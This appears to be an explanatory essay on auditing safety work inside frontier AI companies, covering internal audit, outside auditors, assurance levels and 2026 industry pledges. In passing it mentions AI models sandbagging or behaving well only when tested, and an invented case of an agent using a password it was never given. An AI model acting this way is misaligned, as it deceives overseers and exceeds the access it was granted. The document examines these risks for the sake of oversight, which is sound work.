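# Auditing safety work inside AI companies

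## What internal audit is and what it could check in an AI company

Companies that build the most capable AI systems, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, employ safety teams to find, measure or reduce the dangers of those systems through research, testing or safeguards. The companies publish policies on how they will handle dangerous models and report that their safety work is progressing, but outsiders have few ways to check. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), no existing mechanism can confirm with confidence that the companies' safety claims are accurate or that their practices meet relevant standards. The public can either take every company at its word or rely on weak signals, such as outside assessments based on very limited information and the apparent trustworthiness of senior leaders.

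A company's board of directors has limited ability to oversee risk because its non-executive directors work part-time and depend on what the executives tell them. Schuett (2024), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, described this as a principal-agent problem in which the board is legally responsible for overseeing risk, but the executives hold the information and may tell the board what they think it wants to hear.

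Other industries use audits to deal with problems of this kind. People disagree about who should audit safety work at AI companies. Some favour a unit inside the company, others favour outside firms or public bodies, and some doubt that anyone can certify progress in safety. The debate uses a few terms that have exact meanings in accounting and corporate governance but looser meanings elsewhere.

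### What makes a check an audit

An auditor gathers evidence about something, compares it with criteria fixed in advance, and gives an opinion on whether the two agree. In a financial audit, the criteria come from a recognised accounting standard, and an accounting firm such as KPMG or EY examines whether a company's financial statements follow it. In other audits, the criteria may come from a law, a technical standard or the company's own promises.

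The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's global association, sets much of its vocabulary. The IIA's *Glossary Comparison* (2024) defines criteria as specifications of the desired state of whatever the auditor is reviewing, and a finding as a gap between that state and the actual one. Assurance is a statement meant to raise other people's confidence in an organisation's governance and risk management, as judged against such criteria. A control is any action that management, the board or others take to manage risk and make the organisation more likely to reach its goals. In an AI company, controls include a test that a model must pass before release, a limit on who can copy the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), and a system that flags suspicious use.

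*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) gives an invented example of an internal audit finding. In this example, the company's incident logs don't keep enough of each conversation for investigators to reconstruct what went wrong, because routine deletion removes the data too soon. The auditor rates the problem as medium and recommends keeping flagged sessions for longer, such as 90 days. A named manager responsible for the problem has to respond by a set date.

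Testing a model is different from auditing it. METR, a research organisation, measures what models can do without human help by giving them realistic tasks. The measurement can be used in an audit once one party has set the acceptable result and another states whether the model meets it. The word "auditor" has no settled meaning here. Schuett counts METR as an auditor because OpenAI and Anthropic have commissioned its evaluations, but METR does not see itself as one.

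*ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) standard for assurance on matters other than past accounts, distinguishes two kinds of engagement by who measures the subject. In an "attestation engagement", another party measures it and the auditor concludes whether the reported result is free from material misstatement. In a "direct engagement", the auditor also does the measuring. Suppose a safety team measures how much a model helps a novice carry out a cyberattack, and the company publishes the figure. An auditor who then examines the team's method and records and gives an opinion on the figure is doing attestation. Most auditing of a safety team would be of this kind, since the team has usually done the measuring already.

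### Two meanings of "internal audit"

In corporate governance, "internal audit" means a function that evaluates how well a company manages its risks. It is separate from senior management and reports to the board. Outside corporate governance, people use the phrase for any audit that insiders carry out, such as an engineer's review of another team's evaluation. The rest of the discussion uses the corporate governance meaning.

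Internal audit is easy to confuse with other internal scrutiny in an AI company, because many insiders there check one another. Anthropic has an Alignment Stress-Testing Team with an explicit mandate to show how the company's own methods for making models behave as intended could fail. The team's work is internal scrutiny of safety work, perhaps quite severe. Whether it is internal audit in the strict sense depends on whom the team answers to and whether it takes part in the decisions it reviews.

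Internal auditors don't have to be company employees. Gomez and colleagues note that a company may hire an outside provider for some or all of its internal audit work, and that the British bank Monzo moved from a fully outsourced function to a largely in-house one between 2018 and 2024. Under either arrangement, the function serves the company's board.

### The Three Lines Model

The Three Lines Model is the usual way to describe where internal audit sits in a company. The IIA (2020) issued it as a revision of the older Three Lines of Defense and updated it in September 2024. The model divides the handling of risk among three roles beneath the board. The first line provides the company's products and manages their risks. The second line provides expertise and monitors and challenges the first. Internal audit is the third line, which checks the other two and reports to the board. Unlike the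 first two lines, it is not part of management. External auditors and regulators are outside the three lines and provide additional assurance.

In a company about to release a new language model, the first line is the team that trained the model and the managers above it, up to the executive in charge of research. They are responsible for finding out whether the model can help someone write malicious software, and for dealing with the problem if it can. The second line is a risk team, along with lawyers and compliance staff. It might write the rules for tests before release, run some of the tests, and object when the training team reads a worrying score too generously. An internal auditor checks whether the rules covered the right dangers, whether the tests were carried out as written, and whether anyone overrode the objection, and then reports to the board. The auditor does not decide whether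 the model is fit for release. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023) divides the roles in much the same way, and gives the board's audit committee the task of examining whether the arrangement works, with an outside auditor if necessary.

Safety teams are harder to place within the three lines. In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, Schuett (2022) considered giving technical safety teams second-line duties but tentatively decided against it, partly because these teams rarely see themselves as responsible for managing risk. But the lines describe roles, and one team can have more than one role. Staff who train a model to refuse dangerous requests are doing first-line work, while those who test another team's model and report the result are doing something close to second-line work, even if they don't call it that.

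Neither group is auditing safety work. The IIA lists testing among second-line activities and says that the people who perform these activities are "never fully independent from management", regardless of reporting lines, so far as the activities feed into management's decisions. A safety team with a direct line to the board would therefore still not be an internal audit function. Internal auditors also don't give assurance on activities they are, or recently were, responsible for. If the board asked a safety team to audit the company's testing, and that team had designed a bioweapons test, run it and advised on the release, it would be judging its own work. Likewise, if a company put its head of internal audit in charge of model evaluations, the board would need a qualified third party to audit those evaluations. The safety team may well know far more about the model than any auditor does,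 but it is hard for a board to know how much to infer from a favourable report by people who had a part in the outcome.

The model is widely used, but there is little evidence that it works. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors across 166 countries, three-quarters of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it. Schuett found no good study of whether it helps organisations reach their risk objectives. Critics add that second-line staff often lack the skill to challenge the people they watch, or see only what those people choose to show them, and that dividing responsibility among several parties may leave nobody in charge. For an AI company, the model is useful mainly for identifying who checks whom. Adopting it would be weak evidence that the checks are good.

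### Who reports, how firmly, and on what

The chief audit executive heads internal audit. Under the IIA's model, the board hires and fires this person, approves the audit plan and its resources, and meets with them without management present. Boards usually do this through an audit committee made up mainly of non-executive directors. In an AI company, the chief risk officer, who is a senior manager, might tell the audit committee that a new model falls below the company's danger threshold for cyberattacks. The chief audit executive would tell the committee how far to trust that report, which might be unreliable if, for example, the testers had tried too few ways of drawing the ability out.

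Auditors can give reasonable or limited assurance. For reasonable assurance, as the IAASB defines it, the auditor gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then gives a positive opinion, such as "in our opinion, the company ran every test that its policy required before this year's releases." For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and accepts a greater risk of error, so the conclusion is weaker, such as "nothing has come to our attention to suggest that the company skipped a required test." A press release could easily blur the two conclusions, but the work behind them differs a good deal. The AUASB's *Application and Other Explanatory Material*, guidance from Australia's standard-setter, allows an auditor who gives limited assurance to rely more on questions to staff, examine fewer items, and do little or no testing of controls.

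Auditors also distinguish between a control's design effectiveness and its operating effectiveness. A control has design effectiveness if it would keep the risk in check when people followed it. A rule that two senior staff must approve every copy of a model's weights meets this test only if no technical route lets someone copy them alone. A control has operating effectiveness if it works in practice, for example if the access logs show two approvals for every copy made that year. A company can have one without the other. Gomez and colleagues cite the credit-reporting firm Equifax, which had documented risk registers and incident policies in 2017, but attackers got in through known software flaws it had not repaired.

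They also sketch what a year of such auditing might look like. The chief audit executive ranks the company's risks, traces the steps by which each could lead to harm, and identifies the controls at those steps. In their example, the auditors spend 100 days in the first quarter on whether the company's tests for cyberattack ability are accurate, 100 days in the second on the filters that block harmful outputs, and 80 in the third on whether staff could contain an incident. Some checks are technical, such as comparing cryptographic fingerprints to confirm that the model safety staff evaluated is the one the company shipped. Others only require reading documents, such as checking board minutes for a release that went ahead despite an unresolved safety concern. The auditors' opinions about a model's behaviour go out of date fastest, because attackers keep finding new ways round its safeguards.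 Their opinions about who decides what last longer, but can stop reflecting what the technology is doing.

### Safety work and the promises about it

An auditor would find several kinds of work in a safety team. Some staff test whether models can do dangerous things, especially help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, or act harmfully without human direction. Others build filters, train models to refuse certain requests, watch for misuse after release, or attack the company's own systems to find weaknesses (red teaming). Still others research alignment, the unsolved problem of getting a model to behave reliably as its developers intend.

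A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a set level of ability. The best known are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. These documents are the closest thing an auditor has to ready-made criteria, but the company writes them and can rewrite them. When Schuett surveyed the three frameworks, all contained commitments to pause development and deployment if safeguards fell short of a model's abilities. Anthropic dropped its pledge in February 2026, as Semafor reported that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, so an auditor could no longer have used the old text as a criterion.

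Little checking of this kind seems to have taken place. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone was checking whether companies comply with their own safety frameworks, although companies were commissioning outside evaluations of particular models and obtaining security certificates.

### Three questions for an auditor

A board that asks for an audit of safety work could be asking three rather different things.

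*Did the company do the work it promised?* Answering this is ordinary audit work, though the subject is unusual. The auditor checks the company's records against its framework. If the policy calls for bioweapons tests before every major release, the auditor can list the releases, ask for the dated test reports and note any that are missing. Superficial compliance is harder to catch, because a pause is costly and staff have strong reasons to conclude that their safeguards suffice. Schuett suggests that auditors sit in on meetings and interview staff as well as read documents.

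*Do the controls work?* The auditor needs more technical skill and deeper access to answer this, for instance to test whether a filter stops people who are trying to get around it. But the auditor can compare the results with the control's stated purpose.

Whether safety has advanced is a much harder question for an auditor than whether the company kept its promises, because an opinion on it would need criteria for progress: an accepted measure of safety, a starting point, and a rule for comparing models of unequal ability. Suppose that over a year a safety team published a dozen papers, doubled its number of tests, and halved the share of harmful answers that get past its filter, from 2% to 1%. An auditor could confirm all of those figures and still be unable to say whether the company's systems had become safer. The newest model's harmful answers might do more damage in total even though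 fewer get through, or the model might have learned to recognise tests and behave well during them.

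## The case for internal auditors who report to the board

An auditor who can't say whether a company's systems have become safer can still tell the board how far to trust what the executives report about them. Schuett argues that the companies building the most capable models should set up internal audit functions, and this service is central to the argument.

The board depends on executives for information about risk, but they have strong reasons to make that information sound better than it is, since a bad test result can delay a release on which the company has spent a great deal of money. An audit unit that reports to the board instead of to them could examine the evidence itself. This only works if the unit stays independent in practice, and Schuett accepts that senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors.

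Schuett uses a dispute at OpenAI to show how much can depend on what directors know. In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and some of its members then had to resign after criticism from inside the company and a public outcry. The directors reportedly felt that Altman had withheld important information and lied to them. Schuett says it is difficult to tell what an internal audit function would have changed, if anything. His caution seems right, because the directors were concerned about Altman's candour, and auditors don't check everything a chief executive tells a board. An audit report might have given the directors documented evidence to show the staff, but only if the audit plan had covered the disputed matters.

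Events after the dispute support his case better. OpenAI soon published its Preparedness Framework, which involved the new board in certain safety decisions and let it overrule senior management. Anthropic's policy likewise required its board to approve changes to the policy. A director deciding whether to overrule a release needs a source of information other than the people who want to release the model.

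### Why a company's own tests may mislead the board

Much of what a board hears about dangerous abilities comes from the company's own evaluations. Schuett gives four reasons these evaluations might be wrong or unreliable, and suggests what an auditor could do about each.

A company might not test its models for some abilities. An auditor could examine how staff choose their tests, and could ask other developers, through an industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum, what they test for. This is fairly ordinary audit work, and it could expose a serious gap at little cost.

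It is also often unclear how well a laboratory result predicts what a model will do in the real world. Schuett suggests that auditors use an initial set of results to predict later ones, which would help decision-makers judge how much to trust the results. If scores on short hacking exercises poorly predicted scores on longer ones, for example, the board should put less weight on the short exercises. But even if one test predicts another, both could be poor guides to what happens after release.

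The people who evaluate a model during training are often the people building it. They want to finish quickly and may play down a worrying result, perhaps without realising it. Schuett would have auditors oversee discussions of the results and challenge biased readings. But an auditor who argues with the testers before a release is doing something close to second-line work, and would then be poorly placed to give the board an independent view of that discussion. It might be better for the auditor to listen, then tell the board whether anyone challenged the result and what came of it.

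Most evaluations also show what a model does but not why. A model that can recognise a test might behave well only during the test, or might deliberately do badly to hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Schuett suggests that auditors with enough technical skill could test for deception themselves, perhaps as Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team does. This would be hard for an audit unit, because nobody has a reliable method for detecting such deception. Auditors could more realistically check whether the company had looked for it with the best methods available and had told the board what those methods could miss.

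### A contact for whistleblowers

Schuett also proposes that internal auditors take reports from staff who suspect misconduct. He imagines an engineer who is convinced that a model shows early signs of seeking power, while the research lead wants to release it anyway and threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. The engineer could go to the auditors, who are independent of the research lead. They could take the matter to the board and advise the engineer on how to protect themselves.

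When employees report concerns to internal auditors rather than to a journalist or regulator, dangerous information, such as details of how a model helped with a weapon, stays inside the company. Auditors can also take concerns to the board while a model is still in development, when outsiders may not know that it exists. Schuett admits that this isn't a typical role for internal audit. It would also depend heavily on trust, since an engineer who fears the company may see little difference between the auditors and its other employees.

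### How much support the idea has

Experts on AI governance seem to agree with the idea, though not especially strongly. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, sent 92 experts a list of 50 practices that leading AI companies might adopt, and 51 replied. On a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), having an internal audit team scored an average of 1.3, slightly below the average of 1.39 for all 50 practices. Third-party model audits scored 1.8.

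The survey is weak evidence for internal audit in particular. About half the respondents worked at AI companies, and the researchers chose whom to invite, probably favouring experts they already knew. They didn't ask respondents to explain their answers. They also suspect that the abstract wording made agreement easier, and a majority agreed with 49 of the 50 practices. An expert could easily support "an internal audit team" in principle but object to the cost or powers of a real one.

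Schuett cites more evidence from other industries. Studies link internal audit to stronger internal controls, better fraud prevention and better financial performance, and one found that internal audits of information technology can improve security. These studies are about ordinary companies with familiar risks. Some of the causation may also run the other way, since well-managed companies are more likely to pay for good auditors.

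The case for internal auditors also applies without a profit motive, because the leaders of a public project might be under as much pressure to finish first as any chief executive. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends internal audit for a possible government-led project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of intellectual work. US federal agencies already have internal auditors in their Offices of Inspector General, and the paper adds that the project should have a specialised team to look for gaps in how it manages risk.

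### How the unit could work

Schuett did not specify what such a unit would do from day to day. Gomez and colleagues addressed that question by dividing the possible audits into three levels and comparing them by cost, how much they interfere with releases, and how quickly their findings become outdated.

| Level | What auditors check | Cost | Friction | Findings go stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether tests detect dangerous abilities, and whether safeguards hold up against attack | High | High | Quickly |
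| Surrounding systems | Whether access limits, logging, monitoring and incident response work | Medium | Medium | More slowly |
| Governance | Who decides on releases, what the board hears, and how concerns reach it | Low | Low | Slowest |

Model audits cost the most because they need scarce specialists and repeated testing, and they cause the most friction because they can directly delay a release. Audits of the surrounding systems can borrow methods from established IT and security auditing. They can show whether a company would notice a successful attack on its safeguards, but not how often such attacks succeed. Governance audits mostly need interviews and documents. The ratings are informed judgements, since the paper had no working audit function in an AI company to measure. They still suggest a danger that a company trying to save money and avoid delay would audit its committees but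 not its models. Gomez and colleagues think that auditing all three levels gives the best protection, at the highest total cost.

The company also has to decide whether its own employees or an outside provider will do the audits. Employees know the systems, can follow repairs over several years, and don't need to take sensitive material outside the company. But outsiders may not trust the company to audit itself. An outside provider can start quickly and has experience of auditing elsewhere, but it will know less about the company's technology, and the company will have to share more of its secrets.

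Gomez and colleagues prefer a shared arrangement, in which the company employs a chief audit executive who hires specialists for particular audits. The most sensitive evidence can then stay with the company's own auditors. Gomez and colleagues compare this to METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of its models sabotaging the company's work. METR relied mainly on Anthropic's answers to a detailed list of assumptions and inspected little of the sensitive evidence. This arrangement protects secrets, but the specialist's opinion can be no more reliable than the company's answers.

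Companies in other industries typically audit high-risk areas once a year. Gomez and colleagues report that major AI models come out roughly every 110 days, so an annual audit of a model's safeguards could be three models out of date before the next audit. Quarterly audits would be more current, but they are rare even in high-risk industries because each can take several weeks. The paper suggests reserving them for the highest-risk areas and for the period after a serious incident. Auditors could review an unexpected problem ad hoc in six to eight weeks and give limited assurance. Software could also check some controls continuously, for example by flagging every unauthorised attempt to reach a model's weights. This would spare staff many requests for documents, but the software is expensive to build and must itself be audited.

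Revising the audit plan takes much less work than doing more audits, because it mostly requires the chief audit executive's time. Gomez and colleagues therefore recommend that AI companies revisit the plan during the year, perhaps every quarter. They cite cyberattacks that used Anthropic's models. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that people were still closely directing such attacks, but by November it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did most of the work. The risk rating in an audit plan from that summer would have been too low by the end of the year.

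### A year at an invented company

Suppose a company called Tarnfield releases a major model every February, June and October. It employs a chief audit executive and three auditors, and has some money for outside specialists. The board's audit committee approves 560 days of work for the year.

| When | Audit | Level | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | Did last year's releases follow the safety framework? | Governance | 80 |
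| March–May | Do the tests for cyberattack and bioweapons ability work? | Model | 140 |
| June–August | Can staff copy model weights or misuse unreleased models? | Systems | 100 |
| August–September | Have the testers fixed the faults from the spring audit? | Model | 60 |
| October–December | Could the company contain a serious incident? | Systems | 60 |
| All year | Automated check that the model on sale is the one staff tested | Systems | 40 |
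| As needed | Reserve for ad hoc reviews | Any | 80 |

The spring audit uses records from the February release, so the auditors don't have to wait for an upcoming model, and the testers have time to fix some problems before June. Specialists do part of the technical work. The auditors review the tests again before the October release, because an opinion from May would be weak evidence about a model trained over the summer.

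In July, an engineer discovers that an AI agent working inside Tarnfield has used a password nobody gave it. The chief audit executive takes 50 days from the reserve for a six-week review. The auditors find no sign that other agents have done the same, but they only had time to examine a sample of the logs, so they give limited assurance. The incident also makes the audit of incident response more urgent. If the committee moves that audit forward to August, the auditors won't have time to look at the tests again before October. The audit plan shows the committee that it would then have to choose between releasing a model without knowing whether the testers fixed the spring's faults, paying for more specialists, and delaying the release.

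### Delay and the burden on staff

Schuett concedes that internal audit can slow a company down. He gives the example of GPT-4, which OpenAI released after six months of safety research, risk assessment and further development. He thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws in some of the methods, and that correcting them and repeating the assessment could have added weeks or months. He thinks such a delay would be good for society and might also be good for the company, noting that Alphabet lost 9% of its market value, about $100 billion, after Google's chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. The Bard example gives his argument little support, because an audit of risk management wouldn't look for that kind of fault.

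For a company that releases a model every 110 days, a two-month delay is more than half the time between releases, and competitors without auditors would gain from it. The burden on staff may matter even more. Gomez and colleagues point out that frequent audits take people away from safety and engineering work to give interviews and find documents. If each member of a 30-person safety team spent two weeks a year with auditors, the team would lose more than a year of one person's work.

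A company can reduce these costs by auditing its test methods between releases, as Tarnfield does, and by automating evidence collection. Internal auditors can also coordinate with outside testers so staff don't have to answer the same questions twice. Schuett calls this combined assurance. It also helps the board, which can lose track of what matters when it receives many separate reports.

Some of the delay that audits cause is intended. If auditors discover that a bioweapons test was invalid, the company should repeat the test before the release. Delay is a stronger objection to audits that rarely find anything important, but nobody yet knows how common those would be in an AI company. The objection seems to be a reason to choose audits carefully rather than to go without an audit unit.

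### What the EU Code and the White House Accord ask for

Schuett expected that regulation would eventually be necessary and might require companies to have internal auditors. Two documents have since moved in that direction, though signing them is voluntary.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. According to Gomez and colleagues, Commitment 8 requires a company that signs the Code to decide and document who is responsible for assessing how it identifies, reduces and monitors systemic risks (risks of very large-scale harm). The results must go to the board or an equivalent body. An internal audit function would be a natural way to meet the commitment, but the company can choose another way to organise and staff the work.

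The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a one-page agreement which President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. It asks for four layers of controls and audits, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes in full:

1. Each company will have internal controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to stop them from hacking or otherwise getting into technical systems in unintended ways.
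2. It will "empower an internal team" to ensure that the controls "are operating as intended" and that the company fixes any problems.
3. It will work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls.
4. It will "designate an independent committee of the board of directors" to oversee the people who run the controls and the people who audit them, and to receive reports from both.

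The Accord is voluntary. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that the Accord says only that turning its steps into law may make sense over time. The Accord also leaves out details that an auditor would need. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it names no common auditor or single method of testing, and that the companies are to meet regularly to agree on standards.

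The Accord doesn't say that the internal team must be independent of management. It uses the word "independent" for the outside auditor and the board committee, but not for this team. The fourth layer mentions "internal and external auditors", and the committee receives the internal auditors' reports, so the team may be intended as something like internal audit. But a team can report to a board committee while a senior executive sets its budget and decides who gets promoted. The IIA's model would give the board the power to hire or fire the head of the team, but the Accord doesn't give the committee that power.

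The team's duties are also ambiguous, because they combine an auditor's job, checking that controls work, with one that is partly a manager's, ensuring that the company fixes the problems. Internal auditors recommend fixes and follow up on them, but management makes the fixes. A company could satisfy the text with a real internal audit function, a second-line risk team, or possibly part of its existing safety team.

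CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the signatories met administration officials on 3 December and agreed to form the internal team and hire the outside auditor by 31 December 2026. They also committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have the board committee meet by then to review compliance. The teams may therefore exist a month before the standards they would check the controls against. According to the White House's statement, the team and the outside auditor are meant to "monitor model safety", which sounds more like running a control than auditing one.

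### Which companies have internal auditors

In 2024, Schuett found that none of the leading AI developers seemed to have an internal audit function. He relied on public information, and noted that companies might have such units without announcing them or under another name. The agreement of 3 December 2026 doesn't show whether such units already existed, since a company that promises to form a team may be starting from nothing or giving new duties to existing staff.

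The answer also depends on which part of a company one looks at. Gomez and colleagues describe internal audit as standard in publicly listed companies. The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have an internal audit function that assesses their risk management and internal controls. Nasdaq, which lists Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia, has no equivalent rule, although large companies there usually have internal auditors. Google DeepMind could therefore lack its own audit function while its parent company, Alphabet, has one.

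Auditors in a parent company may never look at a bioweapons test. Schuett notes that internal audit has traditionally concentrated on finance. A listed company can have a large and competent audit department that checks its revenue figures and the security of its payment systems but has no one who could judge a model evaluation. The existence of an audit department is therefore weak evidence that anyone audits the company's safety work. An audit committee charter that covered the company's safety framework would be better evidence, and the annual audit plan would be better still, because it shows how many days the auditors plan to spend on safety.

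## The case for outside auditors with inside access

A board can tell from an audit plan how seriously a company checks its safety work, but customers, insurers and governments rarely see the plan. They depend on the company to tell them whether its internal auditors were satisfied. People who favour outside auditors argue that the public will only believe someone the company doesn't employ. They also argue that this person needs the access an employee has, because the company's public products and published reports leave out much of what an auditor would want to check.

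Miles Brundage and more than 40 colleagues argued for outside auditors with inside access in *Frontier AI Auditing* in January 2026. Like Schuett, they worry that staff in a hurry to release a model may judge it too kindly. They add that staff can't foresee every risk their systems create for other people. Independent auditors bring other kinds of expertise and have less to gain from a quick release. An auditor who works with several companies can also notice that one of them skips a test the others run, which an internal auditor could learn only by asking.

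There is some evidence that outsiders find problems that insiders miss. Government institutes in Britain and the United States tested models before release and found safety issues, which the developers then fixed. This supports outside testing more than outside auditing, because the institutes did not examine how the companies make decisions. Many of the paper's contributors also work at organisations that could expect to carry out the audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce.

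### Why they would audit the whole company

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as outsiders verifying a developer's safety and security claims and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both require "deep, secure access to non-public information". "Frontier" covers general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. The auditors would look at deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of or tampering with models and data, and harms from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence.

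They want auditors to examine the whole company because a correct finding about one model can give a false picture of the rest. They call this an abstraction error. Suppose an auditor correctly finds that a company's public chatbot has strong safeguards, while the company's own staff use a more capable model with fewer safeguards and wider permissions. Anyone who judged the whole company by the chatbot finding would be misled.

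The company could change the chatbot a week after the audit by connecting it to a new tool or loosening a filter, without changing the model. Parts that are safe alone can also be dangerous together. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still do the work in small steps that other software links together. Strong security around the public product offers little protection if a thief can copy the model's weights from a poorly guarded research server and run the model without filters.

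To avoid these errors, auditors would examine the company's models and the software around them, its computing hardware, and its governance. Records of hardware use might reveal a large training run that nobody had mentioned. Governance records and interviews would help auditors judge how far to trust other documents, for instance by showing who wrote a risk report and what pressures that person faced.

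The argument for looking at the whole company is strong, but nobody has a standard method for combining so much evidence into one opinion. Brundage and colleagues call for research to develop such a method. For now, an auditor who has examined six parts of a company should probably report on those six and avoid an overall verdict.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Accountants distinguish between limited and reasonable assurance, while Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Each level gives auditors all the access of the level below, plus more.

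| Level | Duration | What auditors can see | What their conclusion supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with safeguards on or off, and some internal documents | The auditors found no glaring problem in that system, but took most company statements on trust |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the inner workings of key systems, test logs, incident records, and staff in several departments | Direct evidence about the areas sampled, enough to catch carelessness and selective reporting |
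| AAL-3, high | Several years | The full inner workings of all models, training data, and any process or decision | The conclusion is very likely true, and most concealment would come to light |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Records that reveal tampering, the hardware itself, and sites that auditors visit at short notice | The conclusion holds even if a well-resourced company is trying to cheat |

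A company might claim that its new model can't reliably help anyone carry out a new kind of cyberattack. At AAL-1, auditors might spend three weeks running their own tests on the model and report that they found no evidence of the ability. But a more skilled tester might have gotten the model to show it, and the company might have a stronger model that it didn't mention.

At AAL-2, the auditors would repeat a sample of the company's tests to confirm that staff ran them as described. They would look for sandbagging, check that the company followed its own rule for approving the release, and confirm that customers are using the model the auditors examined. They would also verify most or all of the company's safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. But they would still assume that their samples were representative and that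 the company wasn't actively deceiving them.

AAL-3 requires much less of that trust. The auditors follow major training runs and releases as they happen, and check records of computing power for undisclosed runs. They still have to assume that the monitoring equipment works. At AAL-4, they test that assumption too, using several independent teams and inspecting the chips. Brundage and colleagues think governments might need this level to verify an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China.

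Brundage and colleagues estimate, "with very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the two highest levels several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 now as a minimum for all frontier AI, and AAL-2 as the next goal for the most advanced companies. They thought AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026 if companies and auditors agreed on methods and on ways to protect secrets. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with large investments soon.

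Most existing assessments fall below AAL-1, the first level. As of December 2025, most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users, and few looked at how a company manages risk. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits, although METR relied mainly on Anthropic's own answers. They acknowledge that some other professions wouldn't call work at this level an audit.

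### Reviews of a company's own promises

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) makes the narrower proposal that an outside reviewer check whether a company keeps to its own safety framework. Judging whether the framework is good enough would be a separate task, called an adequacy review. Checking compliance is much easier because the company has already written most of the criteria. By May 2025, Anthropic and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, had committed to commissioning such compliance reviews.

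The proposal could benefit the companies as well as the public. Some frameworks define acceptable risk partly by what competitors have released, so a company may relax its own standards if it believes others have relaxed theirs. A published review could reassure it that a competitor is keeping its promises, which an internal audit report read only by the competitor's board couldn't do.

Homewood and colleagues describe three levels of ambition a company could choose from. At the least ambitious, one of the Big Four accounting firms would read the framework and documents about how the company intends to govern itself, and the company would announce only that a review had taken place. At the most ambitious, accountants and technical experts would work together every 12 months to interview staff, examine the company's systems, and turn the framework into a detailed list of controls to test.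 The company would publish a summary and delay certain actions until it complied in key areas.

OpenAI's framework includes a commitment to have third parties audit its security controls. To test whether OpenAI keeps this promise, a reviewer could break it into smaller questions that have clear answers:

1. Has an outside party audited the controls since the last review? The contract and the dated report would show this.
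2. Did that audit cover the systems that hold model weights? The reviewer could compare its scope with a list of those systems and ask security staff what was missing.
3. Did the company fix the faults? If the audit found that too many people could copy the weights, the reviewer could look at who has access now.

If a company promises an audit of its security controls, failing to hold one would be an obvious breach. An audit that covered only the office network would be harder to judge, because the company could say that the network's protections are security controls too. The reviewer should therefore agree with the company on what the promise means before looking at the evidence, and publish that interpretation with the result. Otherwise, the company could argue for whichever interpretation it had satisfied.

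A clean compliance review would not show that a company's safeguards are adequate. The company might commission a thorough security audit every year and still have controls too weak to stop a foreign intelligence service. Companies can also rewrite their frameworks, so a compliance review is most useful if it reports any changes to them since the last review.

There is less evidence on whether reviews make companies behave better. Homewood and colleagues cite research in other fields that found employees perform better when they expect an audit. But staff could improve the paperwork they expect a reviewer to read and leave the tests unchanged, so reviewers need to examine systems as well as documents.

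### The pledges to embed evaluators

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outsiders much more than a yearly review. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", that companies should slow down so that safety work could catch up. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, his first step was for every frontier company to give "ongoing, employee-like access" to embedded evaluators. These are outsiders who work within a company and can see its internal systems and talk to its staff. They would check that the company follows its stated safety practices, report incidents, and help assess whether models behave as intended, both during and after training.

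This went beyond Amodei's earlier position. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei’s new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes a previous essay in which he called for mandatory testing of models by qualified third parties. Testing can show what a finished model does, but an embedded evaluator could also see whether staff had ignored an earlier warning.

Amodei said Anthropic would take this first step whatever other companies did. In a post on X, reproduced in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk support Anthropic CEO’s call to pace AI development* (2026), he promised evaluators "permanent, employee-level access to our systems". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied on 12 September that independent evaluators with "employee-like access" were a great idea and that OpenAI would "do the same". He didn't say whether the access would be permanent or what the evaluators would check. Outlook India's *Why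 AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that his reply was not a full endorsement of Amodei's plan.

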